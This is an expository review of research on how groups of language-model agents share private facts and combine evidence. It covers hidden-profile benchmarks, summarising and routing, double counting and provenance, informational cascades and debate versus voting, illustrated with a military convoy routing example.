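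One task closely resembles the convoy's problem. Four agents act as the leaders of a village and must evacuate it over a bridge to the west, through a tunnel to the east or up a hill to the north. They all know that the towns beyond the bridge and the tunnel have comfortable shelter ready, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. The agents must combine the first two facts to rule out the bridge and the last two to rule out the tunnel, which leaves the hill.

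In each task the agents voted, discussed the options and voted again, and the score is the share of agents that chose correctly. Before discussion, every model scored between 8 and 22 per cent. After discussion, the average across all 15 models was 30.1 per cent. A single agent given every fact was correct 80.7 per cent of the time (the full-information baseline), so discussion recovered only a small part of what the groups knew.

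The models differed widely. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1 per cent after discussion and 98.1 per cent when given all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ended up 75 points below its baseline. Neither a model's size nor its score with all the facts reliably predicted how well its groups pooled information. The GPT-5 versions, for example, did not do substantially better than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

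Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report the same pattern for a partly different set of models, including newer ones. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 43 per cent of the tasks right when they discussed them in fixed speaking turns, and 95 per cent when given all the facts. With all the facts, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 88 per cent and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 61 per cent, but after discussion Llama's groups scored 35 per cent and Phi-4's scored 20 per cent.

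Li and colleagues also tested groups of four people on their three hand-written tasks. The people chatted for 15 minutes and earned a dollar for a right answer. Their accuracy rose from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it, while that of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 was better than the people at drawing the conclusion when given all the facts (73.3 per cent against 60.4), but worse at bringing out the facts in discussion.

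A further experiment confirmed that disclosure was the main obstacle. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every agent list all its information in its first message. GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. Once the facts were shared, the agents could combine them. Without this instruction, weaker groups agreed with the first plausible proposal before members had shared their private facts. Agents in the better groups remarked when a fact was new to them, asked what else their peers knew and gave reasons for disagreeing.

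Some features of the test make the agents look worse than they might in the field. Li and colleagues did not tell the agents that their information differed, whereas an agent in the convoy's collective would know that only it reads the loading list. When they told GPT-4.1 agents about the difference, accuracy on the three hand-written tasks rose from 23 to 37 per cent. The standard instructions also asked for replies of one or two sentences, which encourages an agent to state a preference and leave out the evidence, although a collective with a tight limit on messages would have the same incentive.

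Longer discussions did not help much. GPT-4.1 agents reached 11 per cent after 5 rounds and 23 per cent after 15, then fell back to 13 per cent after 20. Discussion also helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than one in groups of seven. The groups of five, six and seven worked on five new tasks per size, so differences between the tasks may account for some of the decline. But the design also makes the tasks harder for larger groups, because every private fact in the generated tasks is meant to be necessary, and each additional agent adds one more fact that must be shared. If each agent discloses its fact 80 per cent of the time, a group of three shares all its facts 51 per cent of the time and a group of seven 21 per cent.

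### Facts first, opinions later

In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) say that a group has to discuss and process information intensively enough and not too one-sidedly. Rules that make agents disclose facts before they commit to a position can help with both.

The simplest rule is to tell the agents to share everything. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three hand-written tasks from 23 to 47 per cent, but the agents still decided for themselves what was worth mentioning. Li and colleagues then tested three stronger arrangements on 18 tasks. One adds a "secretary", an extra agent that summarises what the others have disclosed after every round. In another, "exchange, then decide", each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option may be wrong. It then sums up the strongest evidence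 and what remains uncertain, and votes.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Secretary | 24% | 71% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent lists all its information first | 93% | 98% |

These gains are probably larger than they would be on the whole benchmark, since Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged only 17 per cent on these 18 tasks after ordinary discussion, compared with 55 per cent on all 65. Even so, the difference between 4 and 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 is too large to dismiss, and "exchange, then decide" takes only three contributions from each agent.

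Full disclosure produces many repeated statements. In the evacuation task, each agent has seven shared facts and one private fact, so four complete lists contain 32 statements of only 11 different facts. With 500 agents and the same seven shared facts, the lists would contain 4,000 statements of 507 facts. Agents would have much less to read if they listed only the facts from their own jobs, as in the convoy's second discussion. But each agent would then have to know which of its facts the others lack, and if it guessed wrong, the missing fact would stay private.

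### Assigned roles

Another remedy is to make one member argue against the group. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, human groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction. Similar experiments suggested that the benefit may shrink when the private facts are harder to bring out.

Among AI agents, the effect of dissent depends on the model. Li and colleagues told one member of a four-agent group to dissent, again on a small set of tasks. Accuracy rose from 23 to 49 per cent with GPT-4.1 and from zero to 28 per cent with GPT-5-Mini, but fell from 89 to 31 per cent with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The Gemini groups had already been pooling their facts well, and the dissenter apparently disrupted that. More dissenters helped some models and hurt others. When the researchers told every GPT-4.1 agent to be confrontational, accuracy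 fell to 2 per cent.

A dissenter can stop a group from agreeing too soon, but it has no more facts than any other member. In the convoy's discussion, a dissenter might object that the north bridge is old, and the others could answer that the satellite picture shows it standing. The objection helps only if it leads the engineers' agent to mention the bridge's weight limit and the loading agent to mention the tankers. Assigning an agent to ask for specific information, such as anything that would stop the heaviest vehicle, is therefore likely to work better than assigning it to disagree.

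### Controlling who speaks and what about

Consilience is a more elaborate remedy from Babu and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Army's Cyber Institute. The program manages the agents' discussion of a hidden profile but doesn't answer the question. Every message goes into a transcript that all agents can read, and each round has five steps.

1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The program averages these figures and measures how uncertain the group is and how much its members disagree. It also checks whether the last message added new evidence or repeated old points, how long the transcript has become and whether the group is growing confident too early. That last warning applies when the leading option has more than 70 per cent support early in the discussion although the latest message added little.
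2. A controller proposes one of four interventions. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading option, to explain a disagreement, to supply a new fact, or to contribute a concise piece of evidence if it has spoken little. Some versions of the controller can also call the final vote. In the simplest version, fixed rules make the choice, such as asking for new evidence when the latest message was repetitive.
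3. The program tries out all the possible interventions on copies of the discussion and scores how each copy looks afterwards. If the controller's choice scores much worse than the best one, the program replaces it. It sets the limit for "much worse" from earlier practice discussions.
4. For a challenge or an explanation, the program calls on the agent that disagrees most with the group. For new evidence, it calls on the agent that has spoken least, since that one is most likely to have something left to tell.
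5. The chosen agent's message joins the transcript, and the cycle begins again until the group votes.

In the convoy's first discussion, such a program would detect strong support for the north bridge after a message that only repeated shared facts. It would then prompt a quiet agent for new information, which might reveal the 20-tonne limit before the vote.

Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 83 per cent with the fixed rules, against 26 per cent with fixed speaking turns. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the controlled groups appear to have worked on only about 45 of the 65 tasks. Babu and colleagues also report results for 15 models without the trials in step 3, which allow a closer comparison. In those results, accuracy was 84.3 per cent with the fixed rules, 28.5 per cent with ordinary turns and 73.1 per cent for agents with all the facts.

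Surprisingly, the controlled groups beat agents that had every fact from the start. Much of that lead comes from small models, which apparently struggle to take in all the facts at once. Qwen3-4B went from 37 per cent with all the facts to 83 per cent in a controlled discussion, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored about 90 per cent either way. The agents with all the facts also voted without any discussion, so they used less computation.

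Babu and colleagues removed one intervention at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points when they stopped calling on quiet agents, 3.8 points when they stopped asking for new facts, and 1.2 points when they removed challenges. Removing explanations of disagreement did not change accuracy. Asking for undisclosed evidence seems to matter more than argument, which fits the finding that agents can reason well enough once they have the facts.

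The trials in step 3 require the most computation. In each trial, one agent writes a message, a model scores it and four agents report their beliefs. With four agents and four interventions, that takes roughly 24 model calls for every message added to the discussion. The trials seem to improve accuracy very little. On the 12 models in both sets of results, the fixed rules averaged 83 per cent with the trials and 82 per cent without them. The trials also support a statistical guarantee on how far the controller's choice in one round can fall short of the best available intervention, as measured by the program's own score, but this does not guarantee that the group's answer is right.

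Shorter discussions were also less accurate when Babu and colleagues ran the system on Qwen3-8B with an intervention drawn at random from those that passed the test. Versions that ran for nearly ten rounds were right 83 per cent of the time, while those that stopped after about three to five rounds were right 63 to 65 per cent of the time. On a second set of tasks, about planning a group's travel, the best controller raised accuracy from 50 to 67 per cent, a much smaller gain than on HiddenBench.

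Accuracy also depends on which agent holds which fact. Babu and colleagues formed a group from four different models and rotated the private facts among them. With the fixed rules, accuracy ranged from 88 to 97 per cent across these rotations. A decisive fact is less likely to be lost if the agent holding it recognises its importance and can state it clearly.

### Fragments of a flag

In HiddenBench, each private fact belongs to exactly one agent. In the field, many agents would see overlapping parts of the same scene, and some of what they saw would be misleading. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), an experiment from NTT Research and Harvard University, comes closer to these conditions. It hides the flag of one of 28 countries and shows each agent a rectangle that covers a sixteenth of it. A fragment containing blue rules out Peru, whose flag is red and white, but a fragment with only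 red and white could belong to either Peru or France.

In the main experiment, the program repeatedly picks two agents at random. One tells the other which country it believes the flag belongs to and gives a one-sentence reason. Each agent remembers only the last eight messages it received. Pavlova and Tanaka ran 40 games for each group size from 4 to 128, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and measured the average share of agents that had the right country at the end.

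This share was highest with 16 agents and then declined. Groups of different sizes also failed in different ways. With 4 agents, roughly 30 per cent of games ended with nearly everyone agreed on a wrong country. With 128 agents that never happened, but almost 60 per cent of games ended in a split between at least two large camps. In one game with the French flag, for example, 4 agents had too little evidence to settle the question, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split into a camp for France and a camp for Peru.

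The shift from wrong agreement to division is clear in the data, but the decline in accuracy is less certain. The share of games with correct agreement fell from about half with 16 agents to a little under 40 per cent with 128, a difference of about five games in 40. A split group can also produce the right answer. If 65 per cent of agents still favour France and 35 per cent Peru, a majority vote identifies the flag correctly, even though the measure counts a third of the group as wrong.

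Pavlova and Tanaka explain the split with a simple model. A few agents hold fragments that seem to settle the question and do not change their minds, while the rest copy what they hear. In one illustration, about 29 per cent of fragments clearly indicate the true country and 16 per cent wrongly seem to indicate a rival. A quarter of the time (0.71⁴), nobody in a group of four has clear evidence for the true country. A group of 16 almost always has someone who does, but 94 per cent of the time it also has at least one agent convinced of the rival. When both kinds are present, neither can win over the other, so the undecided agents keep moving between them. The model explains the split better than it explains the fall in accuracy, which it reproduced only when the researchers entered the actual mix of evidence from each of their games.

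In *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, Engelland (2026) repeats Pavlova's more familiar explanation that large groups split because their members mostly talk to those who already sound like them. This does not fit the main experiment, in which it was random who spoke to whom. A group can evidently split without like-minded circles if its members hold conflicting evidence and hear only a few messages.

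Accuracy also depends on how much weight agents give one another's guesses, and the best weight can depend on how many others each agent hears from. In another version, all eight agents in a group saw one another's guesses in every round. Their average accuracy rose from 54 to 81 per cent as the researchers moved the instructions from relying mostly on one's own fragment towards treating the others' guesses as strong evidence. When agents spoke only in pairs, the strongest version of this instruction worked less well than a moderate one, because it also spread wrong guesses.

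### Ten messages each

All of these groups are far smaller than those in DARPA's plan, which allows for 500 to 100,000 agents and about ten messages from each. The bias towards shared facts becomes extreme at that size. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of mentioning each fact it knows. A group of 500 is then almost certain to bring up the satellite picture, which every agent has, but there is still only a 1 per cent chance that anyone will mention the cracked pier, which only one agent knows about.

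The remedies so far also require every agent to read everything. If each of 100,000 agents disclosed one fact in 30 words, every agent would have to read 3 million words, about five times the length of *War and Peace*. Consilience would run into problems sooner, because it asks every agent for its beliefs before each message, and its rule of calling on the agent that has spoken least can't choose between agents when nearly 100,000 have not spoken.

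The Flag Game offers some evidence that good information helps a large group less than a small one, even when the same share of agents has it. Pavlova and Tanaka gave one agent in eight a fragment that clearly showed the German flag. After ten rounds, this had raised accuracy by about 40 points in groups of 8 but by only about 17 points in groups of 128. The gain also depended on which agent received the fragment. In one group of eight, the researchers ran one game for each of six poorly informed agents, giving that agent the clear fragment and keeping the order of conversations fixed. The gain ranged from 13 to 75 points and was largest for an agent whose information could reach all the others within four rounds.

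### What summaries leave out

A collective can save messages by summarising. For example, 100,000 agents could report in groups of ten, each group to an agent that summarises its reports. Those agents could then pass their summaries on in the same way, until a final agent reads the last ten and recommends a route. This takes about 111,000 messages, well within the budget. No agent reads more than ten reports, and the agents could elect a new final reader if they lost the first one.

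The difficulty is that the summaries have to leave out so much. If the last ten are 300 words each, the final agent reads 3,000 words about 100,000 reports. At 30 words per report, there is room for only 100 of them, or one in a thousand, so the result depends on whether the summarising agents can tell which facts matter. Even if each agent keeps an important fact 90 per cent of the time, the fact gets through all four summaries to the final agent only 66 per cent of the time. If the weight limit and the tankers' weights are passed on separately, both reach the final agent only 43 per cent of the time.

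Even 90 per cent is generous for a hidden profile, because neither fact looks important without the other. An agent that summarises ten reports on bridges may write that all ten are open, some with restrictions. An agent that summarises ten loading lists may give only the total amount of fuel. Both summaries are accurate, but they omit the two facts that together show why the north bridge should not be used.

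In small-group experiments with HiddenBench, a summarising agent called the secretary helped Gemini-2.5-Flash a great deal and GPT-4.1 very little. It could only repeat facts that other agents had already disclosed. In one version of the Flag Game, eight agents reported to a manager that saw no part of the flag. With the same eight agents, a manager running on GPT-5.4 was right 57 per cent of the time, and one running on GPT-4o about 48 per cent. The choice of model for the few agents that combine reports may therefore matter more than the choice for the many that supply them.

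### Sending facts to the right agents

Instead of shortening reports, the collective can send each one intact to the few agents that need it. This keeps the figure of 20 tonnes in the report, but someone has to know which agents need the report. If the collective sorts reports by subject, the weight limit goes to agents that deal with roads and the loading list goes to agents that deal with supplies, so no agent sees both.

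Sending reports at random is unlikely to bring scattered facts together in a large group. Suppose the engineers' agent and the loading agent each send their fact to ten random peers, who do not pass it on. The chance that some agent ends up with both facts is about 22 per cent in a collective of 500 and about one in 800 in a collective of 100,000. Relaying would improve the odds, but each agent that forwards the weight limit has one fewer message for other information, and it has no way of knowing that the limit is worth forwarding.

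Questions may work better than reports, because the holder of a fact can learn from a question why the fact matters. An agent considering the north bridge could ask all the others whether they know of any restriction on it. The engineers' agent would reply with the limit of 20 tonnes, and a second question, about vehicles heavier than that, would reach the agent with the loading list. This applies Consilience's request for new evidence to a specific plan. Two questions to 100,000 agents would take about 200,000 messages, a fifth of the total for a mission, unless the agents could narrow down whom to ask. If 1 per cent of the agents replied to each question, the agent that asked would also have 1,000 replies to read, most of them probably irrelevant.

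A collective could also give the same report to several agents from the start. If three agents hold the weight limit and each has a 30 per cent chance of raising it, the chance that it comes up rises from 30 per cent to 66. If three others hold the loading list, the chance that both facts come up rises from 9 per cent to 43. However, the same number of agents then covers fewer different reports. The copies also need a label showing their source, or three messages about one engineers' report will look like three separate inspections of the bridge.

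## How repetition and imitation strengthen a mistake

An agent that receives the same report from three peers has no more evidence than if it had received it once, unless the peers have checked it. Suppose a scout reports mines at the south bridge, and such a report is four times as likely if the bridge is mined as if it is clear. An agent that had considered mined and clear equally likely should now put the odds of mines at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. But if three peers relay the report and the agent treats their messages as reports from three different scouts, it multiplies the odds by four three times and reaches 64 to 1, or 98.5 per cent, although only one scout has seen the bridge.

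At 80 per cent a planner might send a drone to check the bridge again, but at 98.5 per cent it would probably rule out that route. The mistake is double counting, or treating copies of one report, or reports derived from it, as separate evidence. Using different models and separate sensors reduces the errors that agents share before they communicate, but it does not prevent double counting, which arises when they exchange messages.

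### Reports that arrive by two routes

A report can reach an agent twice if the network has two routes to that agent. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the object-tracking software library Stone Soup, gives an example with three nodes linked in a triangle. One sensor's data reach the node that makes the final estimate by two routes, so that node gives the sensor too much weight and overstates the certainty of its estimate.

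Two agents can also inflate each other's confidence by passing the same report back and forth. Suppose one has heard the scout and holds odds of 4 to 1, while the other knows nothing and holds even odds. Each sends the other its current odds and multiplies its own by the odds it receives. After one exchange both hold odds of 4 to 1, which is correct. After the second they hold 16 to 1, after the third 256 to 1, and after the fourth more than 65,000 to 1.

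Military engineers met this problem long before language models, when ships, aircraft and ground stations began to share estimates of a target's position. If a ship sends its estimate to an aircraft, which merges it with its own and sends back the result, the ship may count its own data as independent confirmation. Delays make this harder to detect, because it is unclear whether the aircraft's latest estimate already includes the ship's last message. In *A graph theoretic approach to data incest management in network centric warfare*, McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy (2005) studied which patterns of delay cause the problem when every node has a sensor and its own program for combining data. A decentralised group of AI agents has much the same structure.

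### Keeping a record of sources

The most direct remedy is to keep a record of each report's provenance, meaning the original observation it came from and who passed it on. If every message based on the scout's report carries that report's number, an agent that receives three relayed copies will count them once and stay at 80 per cent. Naval researchers call such a record a data pedigree. *Data Pedigree and Strategies for Dynamic Level-One Sensor Data Fusion* (Ceruti, Wright and colleagues, 2006) discussed it alongside a US Navy project on distributed tracking, which was already considering how intelligent agents might help.

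Knowing which reports each agent used is not always enough to correct for double counting. Suppose the odds of mines start even and each report multiplies them by four. One agent combines reports 1 and 2, another combines reports 2 and 3, and each gets odds of 16 to 1. A third agent that multiplies the two figures gets 256 to 1, but the three reports justify only 64 to 1. To correct its answer, the third agent has to know that both peers used report 2 and how strong that report was, so that it can divide by four.

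The record also takes up space. Marking each of 100,000 possible sources as used or unused takes 12.5 kilobytes, about 70 times the size of a 30-word report. A short list is enough when a message depends on only a few sources, but the messages that combine the most evidence need the longest records.

### Combining estimates when the record is missing

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for cases in which nobody knows how much two estimates overlap. They called it covariance intersection. Each estimate consists of a best guess μ, such as a position on a map, and a covariance Σ, which describes how uncertain the guess is in each direction. The inverse, Σ⁻¹, measures how much information the estimate contains. If the errors are independent, the correct procedure is to add the two amounts of information. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead.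 In the form that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives, the combined estimate is

Σ⁻¹ = ωΣ₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)Σ₂⁻¹

μ = Σ(ωΣ₁⁻¹μ₁ + (1 − ω)Σ₂⁻¹μ₂).

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the user usually chooses the value that makes the result most precise. Because the two weights add up to one, combining an estimate with a copy of itself adds no information.

Suppose two agents both estimate that the north bridge can carry 20 tonnes, with a typical error of 2 tonnes. If their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 1.4 tonnes. If one estimate is a copy of the other, the typical error is still 2 tonnes. Covariance intersection gives 2 tonnes in both cases. This prevents false precision when an estimate is copied, but it ignores the improvement from a second independent measurement.

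Covariance intersection does better when the two estimates have different strengths. Suppose one drone can locate the vehicles near the south bridge to within 100 metres from north to south but only 1,000 metres from east to west, and a second drone has the opposite strengths. With equal weights, covariance intersection locates the vehicles to within about 141 metres in both directions. Ordinary fusion reaches just under 100 metres if the drones' errors are independent. The margin of error is therefore about 40 per cent larger with covariance intersection, but the combined estimate is still far better than either drone's alone.

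*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that the combined estimate is guaranteed to be cautious only if each estimate that goes into it is cautious too. If an agent has already counted the scout's report three times and claims far more precision than it has, covariance intersection will pass on some of that overconfidence. The collective therefore has to use the method, or provenance records, from the first exchange onwards.

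A similar rule works for odds that start out even. The agent takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds it receives, so three copies of a 4 to 1 report still give 4 to 1. But three independent reports of 4 to 1 would also give only 4 to 1, when together they justify 64 to 1. A collective that always used this rule could never be more confident than its most confident member, so it would lose much of the benefit of having 100,000 agents. The rule makes sense as a fallback for reports whose origins are unclear. Such reports are likely to be common, since Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that errors are routinely not independent when several machines observe one scene.

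### Why ordinary language makes this harder

A tracking system sends messages in a fixed format, with fields for position, uncertainty and time, but language models write in sentences and reword what they pass on. The engineers' agent might report that a pier of the north bridge has cracked and that the weight limit is 20 tonnes. One peer might turn this into advice to keep heavy vehicles off the north bridge, and another might write that the flood damaged the bridge. An agent that receives all three could easily conclude that the bridge has three separate problems. A program that compares wording would also miss the repetition, because the messages share few words.

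Asking the model for its sources may not solve the problem. A model writes each message from everything in its input and what it learned in training, and it has no reliable list of which parts affected its conclusion. Its answer about sources is also generated text, and may omit a source or invent one. Sentences also don't come with a covariance to show how uncertain they are, so if an agent writes that a bridge is "probably" mined, its peers can only guess whether it means 60 per cent or 90.

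Software outside the model could keep the record instead. The adaptors that DICE plans to attach to its agents, for example, could note which messages an agent had read before it wrote its own. But they would have to treat everything the agent had read as a possible source. If each agent reads ten messages before writing one, the list could reach 100,000 sources after five steps. Almost any two messages would then seem to share sources, so the record would be of little use.

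It would be safer for agents to forward original reports word for word, each with its number, and to mark their own conclusions separately. Other agents would then count only the originals as evidence, but messages would be longer.

### Cascades

A group can also go wrong without counting any report twice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, analysed people who decide one after another. Each has some private information and sees what earlier people chose, but not what they knew. At some point it becomes reasonable for a person to ignore their own information and follow the others. The economists call this an informational cascade.

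In the convoy version of the model, agents say one after another whether the north bridge is safe for the tankers. The bridge is unsafe, and each agent has a private observation that is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other agents' observations.

1. The first agent has nothing else to go on, so it says what its own observation suggests. It is right 70 per cent of the time.
2. The second agent can work out from this answer what the first one observed. If its own observation agrees, it gives the same answer. If not, the two observations cancel out and it tosses a coin.
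3. If the first two agents gave the same answer, the third gives it too, whatever it has observed. If they disagreed, their answers cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

The chance that the first two agents both answer correctly is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½), or 59.5 per cent. The chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 19.5 per cent. In the other 21 per cent of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. Eventually some pair agrees, and everyone after it follows. About 25 per cent of groups therefore settle on the wrong answer (19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5)).

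Adding agents does not lower that figure. A cascade starts after between two and three agents on average, and the chance that none has started after ten is less than 1 in 1,000. A line of 100,000 agents is right about 75 per cent of the time, hardly better than a single agent. If 101 of the agents voted without hearing one another, their majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

Every agent in this example reasons correctly. Two matching answers put the odds at only about 3 to 1 in their favour, because the second agent may have tossed a coin. Even so, they outweigh a private observation that is right 70 per cent of the time, which gives odds of 7 to 3. The third agent therefore improves its chance of being right by following them, but its answer then reveals nothing about what it observed. Every later agent, including the 100,000th, has the same evidence from earlier answers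 as the third.

Double counting makes cascades much worse. If an agent hears 20 peers in a row call the bridge safe, it should put the odds that the bridge is safe at only about 3 to 1, because most of those peers may be following the first two. If it treats the reports as 20 independent observations, it will put the odds at more than 20 million to 1.

A cascade among careful agents is easy to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the agents are following one another based on very little information, so a little more can change their minds. In the example, any agent whose private evidence is right more than about 75 per cent of the time will trust it over the other agents' choices. The agent with the engineers' reports could reverse the cascade if the others knew how good its evidence was. If the agents were careless, one such agent would have almost no effect.

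The cascade also depends on agents giving only their conclusions. If each agent also shared its observation, later agents could add up the evidence, and a long enough run of contrary observations would correct an early mistake. Language-model agents can also send observations and reasons, so they don't have to behave like the agents in the cascade model. They come closest to doing so when their messages are too short for much more than a recommendation.

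### Who the group listens to

In most collectives, agents will exchange messages repeatedly with the same few neighbours rather than speak one after another. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) models this situation with a simple rule. Every agent starts with an estimate that is right on average but contains an independent error. In each round, it replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the estimates held by the agents it listens to, possibly including itself. The weights never change, and no agent tries to correct for repetition.

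If the network is connected and does not make beliefs oscillate, all the agents reach the same estimate, which is a weighted average of their initial beliefs. An agent's influence is its weight in that average. Golub and Jackson prove that the estimate approaches the truth as the group grows if, and only if, the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. Agents that repeat one another can therefore reach a good estimate as long as each agent's initial information is repeated to a similar extent.

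Suppose 100,000 agents each exchange estimates with ten others and give equal weight to every estimate they receive. Each agent then has one 100,000th of the influence on the final estimate. Influence in networks of this kind is proportional to an agent's number of links. If one more agent joins and exchanges estimates with everybody, it has one twelfth of all the links, counted from both ends. One twelfth of its error then carries into the final estimate, however large the group becomes. The group's effective number falls from about 100,000 to about 144, even though the ordinary agents still give ten elevenths of the weight to one another's estimates.

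Such an agent might be an official leader, but it could also be the one that interprets the satellite pictures for everyone else or writes the summaries that all the others read. A small group can have the same effect if everyone listens to it, even indirectly. DICE allows agents to elect temporary leaders, who could come to influence what the group believes as well as who does what. It would help if leaders assigned tasks without announcing what they thought of the bridge.

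Golub and Jackson note that how quickly a group agrees is unrelated to how accurate it is. If everyone listens to one agent, they agree almost at once on whatever that agent believed, even if it was wrong.

### What debate does to language models

Developers often let language-model agents debate, hoping they will correct one another. Each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and answers again. After a few rounds, the group votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much of the improvement comes from the debate and how much from having several agents vote.

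Each group had five agents that all ran on the same small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The seven tests covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense and judgements about which chatbot reply people would prefer. In a full debate, every agent saw all the others' answers, and in a sparse debate, each saw only some of them. In a central debate, one agent combined the answers after every round. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the seven tests.

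| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Full debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Full debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse debate, five rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Central debate, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Central debate, five rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

With both models, a vote on the first answers beat every form of debate. For Qwen, five rounds of debate left the group slightly worse than a single agent. Much of Qwen's loss came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 per cent of the time, but groups using full debate fell to 76 per cent after two rounds and 67 per cent after five. On the other six tests combined, two rounds of full debate and a simple vote both scored a little over 73 per cent.

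Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief is like an urn of balls, each standing for a possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, then adds a matching ball for each answer its peers give. Suppose its urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, and it hears from five agents that are equally accurate. On average it adds three right balls and two wrong ones, which makes nine right balls out of 15, still 60 per cent. But if all five peers happen to be right, its chance of answering correctly rises to 73 per cent, and if only one is right, it falls to 47 per cent.

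The paper proves that if an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, the agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Debate can then make the agent more or less accurate on a particular question, but it does not raise its expected accuracy. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts.

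This also helps to explain why debate can lower the accuracy of the vote. Five independent agents that are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 68 per cent of the time. If debate brings them all to the same answer without making that answer any more likely to be right, their vote is right only 60 per cent of the time, because they now make their mistakes together. This does not easily explain Qwen's fall in arithmetic to 67 per cent, which is well below the 81 per cent that a single agent scored. Some agents probably gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

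The model leaves out the reasons that agents give. Only the number of agents supporting an answer changes beliefs, so a sound argument has no more effect than a bad one. If agents can recognise a sound argument, debate should help, and a few results point that way. On the medical questions with Qwen, full debate scored slightly higher than a vote, at 80.5 per cent against 79.4, and at 84.2 against 82.4 when the agents had roles such as doctor or psychologist. On school mathematics with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate and voting scored almost the same. Two rounds of full debate scored 94.0 per cent and the vote 94.3, while a single agent scored 75.7.

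All the agents in these tests also had the same information. In HiddenBench, where each agent holds a different fact, discussion raised the average score even though much private information stayed hidden. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because when the engineers' agent reveals the weight limit, the others learn something they could not have got from any number of votes. Debate is much less likely to help when everyone has the same evidence.

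When the researchers also stopped any agent that had once given the right answer from changing it, Qwen's average after five rounds of full debate rose from about 71 to 83 per cent. Nobody could use this method in practice, since it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how often agents abandon a right answer after hearing from their peers.

Two practical versions used the majority's view as a substitute for the truth. In one, agents that agreed with the previous majority kept their answers. In the other, each agent adopted the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, averaging about 74 to 76 per cent, but neither beat voting without debate, which scored 76.9 per cent. In the convoy's case, both versions would make the agents more confident in the wrong bridge, because all four initially favour the north.

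### Writing down a judgement before hearing others

The simplest protection is for every agent to record its own judgement, and the evidence for it, before it reads anyone else's. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the vote without debate recorded judgements this way. Recording them first would also prevent the cascade among the 100,000 agents, because the group could count what each agent observed instead of what each agent decided after listening to the others.

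This can help even if only some agents work alone. In the cascade model, if 101 agents decided in isolation and the rest followed their majority, the whole group would almost always be right. In practice the errors of the 101 agents will overlap, so the benefit would be smaller. It would therefore make sense to choose agents with different models and sensors for this task.

Sending each recorded judgement once would take 100,000 messages, a tenth of the total that DARPA plans for a mission of that size. Agents can add up votes in small groups and pass on the totals without losing anything, whereas summarising written reports loses some of their content. Each agent must report to only one group, or the totals will include some votes twice.

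A vote on first judgements would still send the convoy north, so the agents need to discuss their judgements afterwards. One reasonable rule is to let an agent revise its judgement only if it can name a fact it did not have before. The loading agent could switch to the south bridge after hearing about the 20-tonne limit, but not merely because three peers disagreed with it. Nobody appears to have tested this exact rule on a large group of language models.

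### Fewer links

Another option is to let each agent hear from fewer peers, so that a mistake spreads more slowly and some agents form a view before it reaches them. The debate experiments give this only limited support. After five rounds, Qwen agents in sparse debates scored 79 per cent in arithmetic, compared with 67 in full debates, and 87 per cent in school mathematics, compared with 83. When the Qwen agents had different roles, the gap in mathematics was wider, at 86 per cent compared with 74. But sparse debates did worse in formal logic (44 per cent compared with 48), and Llama agents had almost the same overall average in both kinds of debate.

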